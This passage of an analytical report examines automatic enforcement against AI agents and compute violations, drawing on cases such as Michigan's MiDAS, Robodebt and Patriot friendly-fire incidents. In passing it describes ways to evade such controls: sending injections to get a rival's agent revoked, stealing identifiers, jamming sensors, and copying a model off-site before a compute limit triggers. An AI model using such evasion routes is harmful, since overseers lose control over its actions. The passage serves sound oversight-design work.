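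The proposals also differ on how final revocation should be. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates suspended agents from retired ones and keeps the records of both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised agent may remain a dormant threat if its registration survives, and calls for a fast way to erase that registration everywhere. Erasure is safer than suspension if the agent really is compromised, but not if the alarm is false.

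AI companies already cut off customers in large numbers. Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received 52,000 appeals in that period and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent of the appeals. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because most banned users did not appeal.

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware reports that access returned after 15 hours and that the suspension was a false positive, probably from an automated system. Belo could formally appeal only through a web form.

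A cut-off can stop many more agents when they run on the same model. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and a related model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic disabled both for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality. According to Fortune (2026), access to Fable 5 returned after two weeks. People made these decisions, but an automatic order against a widely used model would stop just as many agents.

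### Deposits need a judge

In slashing, two contradictory signatures prove the offence. Few promises about an agent's behaviour are that easy to check, so most deposit schemes automate the payment but leave someone else to decide whether the agent broke its promise.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tries to keep the verdict simple. A provider makes a specific promise, such as that its email assistant will write only to people on a list, and deposits collateral. Software records what the agent does. A user who believes the agent broke the promise posts a bond and files a challenge. A verifier then compares the record with the promise, and the user receives a payout only if the verifier finds a violation. This check works for a list of recipients but would be much harder for a promise to give sensible advice.

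*Quantifying Trust* (2026) likewise has an evaluator decide whether collateral is lost. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) sends disputes to an arbitrator and lets neither the operator nor the customer release the money alone. It also requires the bond to cover all open risks plus the largest possible payout on any new action. With a bond of $10,000 and $7,000 already at risk, an agent could take an action with a maximum payout of $3,000 but not one of $4,000.

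The size of the bond also limits the deterrent. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes destroying a deployer's bond after verified harm, but capping the deployer's liability at the bond as long as the agent stayed within its authorised limits. A deployer with a $10,000 bond would be liable for only $10,000 even if an authorised action did $1 million of harm. The cap is meant to persuade companies to join, so raising it would strengthen the deterrent but make joining less attractive.

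### Promises and threats use the same machinery

Hammond and colleagues call the power to make commitments "dual-use". It can build trust that people could not build alone. For example, an AI system can commit to erasing private information after a negotiation, whereas a person cannot forget at will. Agents could also carry out agreements with conditions too complicated for an ordinary contract.

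But a criminal can use the same power for extortion. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the victim is more likely to pay if a device guarantees the return of the files. An agent could also use a commitment to shift its risks onto others.

Commitments can lock in mistakes even when they are generous. Hammond and colleagues mention Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which some people blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy. An agent bound to a cooperative policy can likewise lose heavily to others who adapt to it. In a network, a few agents' commitments could set off many more.

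They suggest restricting which commitments agents may make and designing agents that can renegotiate them fairly. They also favour reputation, which agent identifiers would make possible, over binding devices. A reputation for carrying out threats is hard to acquire, because an agent has to carry out some threats and escape punishment for doing so. These are arguments rather than findings, since agents with strong commitment powers are not yet widespread.

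### Two automatic systems that punished people

The best evidence on how mistaken penalties behave at scale comes from two governments that automated penalties against their own citizens.

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided unemployment-fraud cases in Michigan. If a claimant did not return a questionnaire, the system found fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost wages, homes and access to credit.

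*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports that the state reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part. The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). In most of the reversed cases, the state had overpaid the claimant, but the claimant had not intended fraud, which was the basis for the penalty.

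Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, looked for overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then studied on benefits for six months with no earnings. The system would calculate A$1,000 of income for every fortnight, including those in which the person correctly reported nothing. Unless the person could explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

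Income averaging was almost bound to fail. An Austaxpolicy analysis showed that, among recipients with earnings, no more than 10 per cent in any of the main benefit groups had a stable income throughout the year. Michigan's agency had made a similar mistake, averaging quarterly wages in 72 per cent of the reversals in one batch (State of Michigan, 2017).

| | Michigan's MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
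| Scale | Fraud alleged against 49,910 people | Unlawful debts of A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people |
| Time until automatic decisions stopped | 22 months | 4 years and 4 months |
| Money to return | Over $20.8 million | About A$751 million |
| Further compensation | $20 million, approved in January 2024 | A$112 million settlement in 2021; up to A$475 million more approved in June 2026 |

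The Robodebt figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The last payments are due in 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily (2026) puts the cost of the failed scheme at more than A$2.4 billion. Refunds and compensation cannot undo all the harm, which the court noted included many documented deaths connected with the debts.

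### Which lessons carry over to agents?

Both governments could have stopped their systems at any time. Australia continued even though tribunals had repeatedly rejected income averaging and its own lawyers had advised that the method was unlawful. Both governments were collecting money from the errors, and an override does little good if the people who hold it gain from not using it. An enforcer that kept the deposits it seized from agents' operators would have the same incentive not to intervene.

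For AI agents too, silence is poor evidence of guilt. An agent that fails to answer an inspector's query may be hiding something, or its network connection may have failed. An automated system also repeats a bad assumption in every similar case, whereas a single clerk's mistake affects fewer people. Michigan's figures suggest that adding a human reviewer helps but does not solve the problem, although the cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the rest.

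These cases differ from those involving AI agents in other ways. Welfare recipients had to find old payslips, while an agent can supply a complete record within seconds. An operator can restart a wrongly suspended agent without the lasting harm that eviction does to a person. But the effects of a mistaken freeze can spread within minutes and may harm people waiting for wages. Operators can also replace a banned agent, whereas a welfare recipient cannot get a new identity, so a penalty that frightened every claimant might barely affect a determined operator.

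### A frozen payment agent

Suppose one agent pays bills for 200 firms. Each firm has one payment due every day, and the due times are spread evenly over the 24 hours. A detector mistakes a burst of ordinary payments for theft and freezes the agent. The firms' purchasing agents have promised to pay suppliers on time, so they start to default, and the suppliers' agents immediately stop deliveries.

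About 8 firms have defaulted after one hour, 125 after 15 hours (the length of Belo's outage), and 200 after a day. None of these firms broke a rule. A firm without supplies cannot fill its own orders, so one default can cause others. If each default causes half a further default on average, the totals double.

The damage depends on the response. Suppose investigators need 15 hours to establish what happened. The table compares a permanent ban, a one-hour pause, and a spending cap of $5,000 per payment and $20,000 per hour. A tenth of the firms' payments exceed $5,000, and the rest fit within the hourly cap.

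| Response | First-round defaults after a false trigger | Possible theft if a thief really controls the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 125 by the time investigators finish; all 200 within a day if nobody lifts the ban | None after the ban |
| One-hour pause | About 8 | None for an hour, then no limit |
| Spending cap | 12 or 13 in 15 hours | Up to $300,000 in 15 hours |

Pausing an agent works best if somebody can investigate within the hour. Otherwise, it only delays a theft. A spending cap suits slower investigations because most business continues and the possible loss is known. A ban makes sense once investigators have proved a serious violation, or when even another hour of activity could be disastrous. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes spending ceilings that depend on an agent's tier, but leaves their enforcement to later work.

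The number of defaults also depends on the other firms' rules. If suppliers' agents waited an hour before stopping deliveries, the one-hour pause would cause no defaults, but a 15-hour freeze would still cause about 117.

### Getting a rival cut off

Competitors can also use automatic enforcement against each other. Hammond and colleagues describe coordinated abuse of rating and moderation systems, as well as "brigading" on social media, in which groups of people or bots work together to suppress harmless content. Agents could file false reports in the same way, with very little effort.

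Requiring a bond from the accuser helps, but the bond must be larger if the penalty takes effect before review. Suppose a company gains $10,000 if its rival's agent goes offline, reviewers uphold 10 per cent of false reports, and the accuser loses the bond if reviewers reject the report. A bond of just over $1,111 makes lying unprofitable if the freeze comes only after reviewers uphold the report, but the bond has to exceed $11,111 if the freeze comes as soon as somebody files it.

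The larger bond would also deter honest victims from reporting. A customer who lost $200 and has a 90 per cent chance of winning expects to recover $180. That justifies filing a report under the smaller bond, where the expected loss is about $111, but not under the larger one, where it is about $1,111. A system that freezes first and investigates later therefore either invites false reports or discourages true ones. The insurance scheme avoids much of this problem because a challenge only sets aside the possible payout until the verifier decides.

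A rival might get an agent cut off without filing a report. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists unusual request patterns and detected injections (malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads) among the triggers for revocation. If detecting an injection were enough to cut an agent off, anyone could stop a competitor's agent by sending it one, even if the agent ignored the instruction. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could use identifiers to find particular agents, or steal the identifiers. Violations committed under a stolen identifier would look like the real operator's, and an automatic system would take that operator's deposit.

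## Can an automatic response be both believable and stoppable?

When a detector freezes an innocent company's agent, the company needs somebody who can undo the freeze. But a guilty company will appeal to the same person, and it may break the rule because it expects the appeal to succeed. Nuclear forces face an extreme form of this conflict because they must always be ready to launch but must never launch by accident or without authority. Horowitz and colleagues discuss this as the "always-never dilemma", and the political scientist Scott Sagan considers it effectively impossible to meet both demands.

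### When an override strengthens a threat

An override can strengthen deterrence if it mainly spares the innocent, because a target complies when breaking the rule raises its chance of punishment by enough. In an earlier example, a system that punished 90 per cent of the guilty and 35 per cent of the innocent failed to deter, because breaking the rule earned 60 and added only 55 to the expected penalty. If a reviewer cancels 80 per cent of the mistaken punishments and 10 per cent of the deserved ones, the system punishes 81 per cent of the guilty and 7 per cent of the innocent. Breaking the rule then adds 74 to the expected penalty, which is more than the 60 it earns, so the target complies.

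The same reviewer would slightly harm a more accurate system. If only 5 per cent of the innocent faced punishment before review, the reviewer would lower the added penalty from 85 to 80.

These figures assume a reviewer who tries to separate the guilty from the innocent. An enforcer who asks whether the punishment is worth carrying out, like the one in the two-move game, would cancel every punishment, and the machine would deter nobody. It therefore helps to allow an override only when the violation didn't happen. An enforcer who wants to relent can still pretend to have found an error, but this is harder if the reviewer loses nothing by punishing and has to publish the evidence for each cancellation.

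### One minute to intervene

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the electronic query that distinguishes friend from foe. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

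Almost everything that could have corrected the mistake was missing. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider airspace. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, though Iraq posed a narrower threat. The battery's crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

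*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, attributes much of this trust to the Army. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode and could not fire until a person confirmed the target, but the operator approved the wrong target.

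After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check before firing. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts in *Patriot Wars* that units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired automatically. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor destroyed it.

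The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get that permission, so in Hawley's view the rule removed Patriot from combat. The new rule, which replaced a standby arrangement that had failed to stop a mistake, would also have stopped many legitimate shots.

An operator with an override needs enough time to use it, information that the original fault has not affected, and a clear understanding of what each control does. The operator's training and superiors must also make it acceptable to disagree with the machine. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that these conditions are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field.

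### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers have also found automation bias outside Patriot's crews, who may have been unusually trusting. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had ten seconds or less to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answers. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background in AI therefore seems to make people most likely to follow its advice. However, the figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

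In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
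| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, which suggests they paid attention to reliability. But the experiment did not randomly assign military training, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52 per cent, although the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably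 not representative of the average military.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the last row to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. That reading is doubtful, because the number of trials suggests that the row includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. Aversion can be dangerous, though. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification.

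The experiment probably understates the problem for automatic enforcement. Participants had to change an answer to follow the machine, whereas the holder of an override has to act to stop it. The study could not test whether people fail to act when a machine does not prompt them. A more reliable machine may not help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The supervisors of a system that rarely gives a false alarm may therefore be the least attentive when one occurs.

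### Confirmation, delay and small first steps

Independent confirmation, as with the two detectors considered earlier, means fewer mistakes reach a supervisor. The Tornado might have survived if the battery had been able to send the other query. But a violator then has to defeat only one of the two sensors to prevent confirmation. If it can jam one of them in 30 per cent of attempts, at least 30 per cent of its violations will go unconfirmed. Designers can reduce this advantage by having inspectors sent whenever a sensor goes silent.

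A delay gives people time to find an error, but it also gives a violator time to profit. The DAO's waiting period, for example, kept the stolen ether recoverable. But suppose a violation earns $10,000 a day until the penalty arrives, and the violator expects an 80 per cent chance of losing $500,000. On average, the violator loses $100,000 if the delay is 30 days but gains $200,000 if it is 60 days. A temporary hold that stops the earnings on the first day solves most of this problem, and it can be automatic because it is easy to lift.

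The designer must also decide what happens if nobody acts before the delay ends. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator agrees. If a review panel fails to reach a decision in 30 per cent of cases and the response then lapses, a violator has a reason to cause confusion. The violator gains nothing from a deadlock if the response goes ahead by default, as the UN sanctions on Iran did. But an innocent party also suffers if the panel deadlocks, so this default suits reversible responses.

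Starting with a small response reduces the damage from each mistake. In the earlier break-even example, a system whose responses did a twentieth of the damage could have about 40 times as many false triggers and still break even. However, a company that makes $1 million from a violation will treat a $50,000 fine as a business expense unless a harsher step soon follows. The target also needs enough time between steps to change course, which China's trading halts did not provide. Ethereum's slashing is the best working example of a graduated penalty, although it refunds nothing.

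Denial makes an override less dangerous, because an enforcer that loses little by blocking an act has little reason to relent. But the violator may also lose little by failing. Suppose an attempt costs 1, success is worth 50 and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. The violator gains an average of 1.5 per attempt and has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A penalty of 1.6 for each failed attempt would make trying unprofitable, and would be small enough to refund easily after a mistake.

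### Who can cancel, and for how long?

A single person with an override is easy to bribe, threaten or persuade. A panel is harder to sway, but it may also fail to clear the innocent. Suppose each of five members, deciding independently, would wrongly clear a guilty party 20 per cent of the time and recognise a false trigger 90 per cent of the time.

| Votes needed to cancel the response | Chance that a guilty party escapes | Chance that the panel clears an innocent party |
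|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | More than 99.9% |
| Three of five | 6% | 99% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 59% |

A majority rule does well on both counts here. It would do worse if the members belonged to allied governments or all relied on the same faulty report, since they would then make the same mistakes. A panel is also slow. The Air Force's permission rule added only one authority to Patriot's decisions, and even that took too long against a ballistic missile.

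An expiry date limits how long a badly designed system can do harm. At a rate of 0.14 false triggers a year, the chance of at least one is about 3 per cent in 90 days, 13 per cent in a year and 75 per cent in ten years. Renewal also gives the designers a chance to correct the sensors, the trigger and the conditions under which supervisors work. But a violator can wait for the system to lapse, or lobby against its renewal. If the enforcer must renew it a year before it expires, a refusal at least leaves time to arrange something else. The snapback clause's fixed end date may have pushed the European governments to act, but only after six years of violations.

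### Threats that are only likely

An override makes punishment less certain, but deterrence may not require certainty. In the two-move game, a punishment chance of about 29 per cent was enough to deter the violator, so the enforcer could cancel up to about 71 per cent of deserved punishments without losing the deterrent. This works only if the penalty is large compared with the gain and the target does not underestimate the risk.

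The survey of British MPs provides some evidence that a vague threat can be almost as believable as an explicit one. After a warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, the MPs put the average chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3 per cent if NATO crossed the line. An explicit threat raised this to only 38.5 per cent. The explicit threat made more difference to the public in Schwartz and Horowitz's first study, where support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. But it also made respondents see Russia as more threatening and increased their support for military spending, neither of which would help Russia. Everybody read the vague warning first, so some of the change may come from reading a second scenario. The vague warning also came from a leader with a large nuclear arsenal and a record of nuclear threats, which most enforcers lack.

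American policy under NSDD-13 relied on this kind of uncertainty about launch on warning. But an adversary can learn from small violations, which weakens the deterrent. Suppose a target thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an enforcement system is switched on, and that a working system would punish 60 per cent of violations. The overall chance of punishment is 30 per cent, just enough to deter the violator in the game. Then somebody breaks the rule and nothing happens. The target should now put the chance that the system is on at 29 per cent and the chance of punishment at 17 per cent, so it will break the rule too.

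A public lottery would avoid this. If everybody knows that the system is on and punishes a random 30 per cent of violations, a violator who escapes once learns nothing about their chances next time. An enforcer that wants to rely on uncertainty should therefore make the odds public and leave only the outcome to chance. It cannot easily do this with an override, because nobody knows how likely a person is to relent.

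### A design for one compute violation

Suppose states agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and a training run at a registered data centre passes that limit. The data centre has 100,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a day at full speed adds about 3.5 per cent of the limit. The chips have meters and renewable licences of the kind that researchers have proposed but nobody has yet deployed at scale.

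| Step | What is automatic? | What can people undo? | What does a violator gain from the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm: the meters show that the run has passed the limit | Notice to the operator and inspectors, and a hold on moving the model off the site | Everything except a short delay in moving files | Up to a day at full speed, until the next step ends: 3.5% of the limit |
| Second confirmation, within a day: the site's electricity records | The comparison; missing records count as confirmation | Everything | Nothing beyond the same day |
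| Slowdown to a tenth of full speed | The slowdown | The speed, at once; not the lost time | Time to prepare a defence or put pressure on the panel |
| Review, for 14 days | Only the clock | The slowdown, on any day | 4.8% of the limit |
| Decision by a five-member panel, within 7 days | A further slowdown to 1% of full speed if the panel is deadlocked | Either slowdown | 2.4% of the limit |
| Disabling | The chips stop when the panel withdraws their licences | The licences; not lost customers or broken contracts | No more computing on these chips |

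Three of the five panel members can end the slowdown, but only by publishing evidence that no violation took place. Disabling the chips takes four votes because it does more harm. If neither side has enough votes, the speed falls to 1 per cent and the panel votes again each month. A month of stalling would then add only 1 per cent of the limit. The slowdown has no expiry date, since a violator could wait for that date to pass, but the agreement lapses after two years unless its members renew it.

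In the 22 days before the panel has to decide, a violator gains extra computing equal to about 11 per cent of the limit, compared with 76 per cent without the slowdown. The states could allow for this by setting the first alarm at 8.9 × 10^25 operations, though some legal runs would then set it off. An innocent operator who proves within three days that the meter was faulty loses the equivalent of 2.7 days of computing. That is tolerable for a training run but could be serious for a business that uses the same chips to serve customers.

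This design never destroys the chips, because a chip without a licence is already unusable. Losing the use of 100,000 chips is also a heavy punishment, so the threat does not depend on denial alone.

The most valuable thing a violator could gain from the delay is a copy of the model. With 1,000 undeclared chips, the violator could train that copy for another 10^25 operations in about ten months, out of the panel's reach. The hold on moving the model therefore starts with the first alarm, before anybody has confirmed the violation. Waiting a day to move a file does an innocent operator little harm. But a violator who planned ahead would copy the model before the run reached the limit, and then only inspectors looking for undeclared chips could stop the training.
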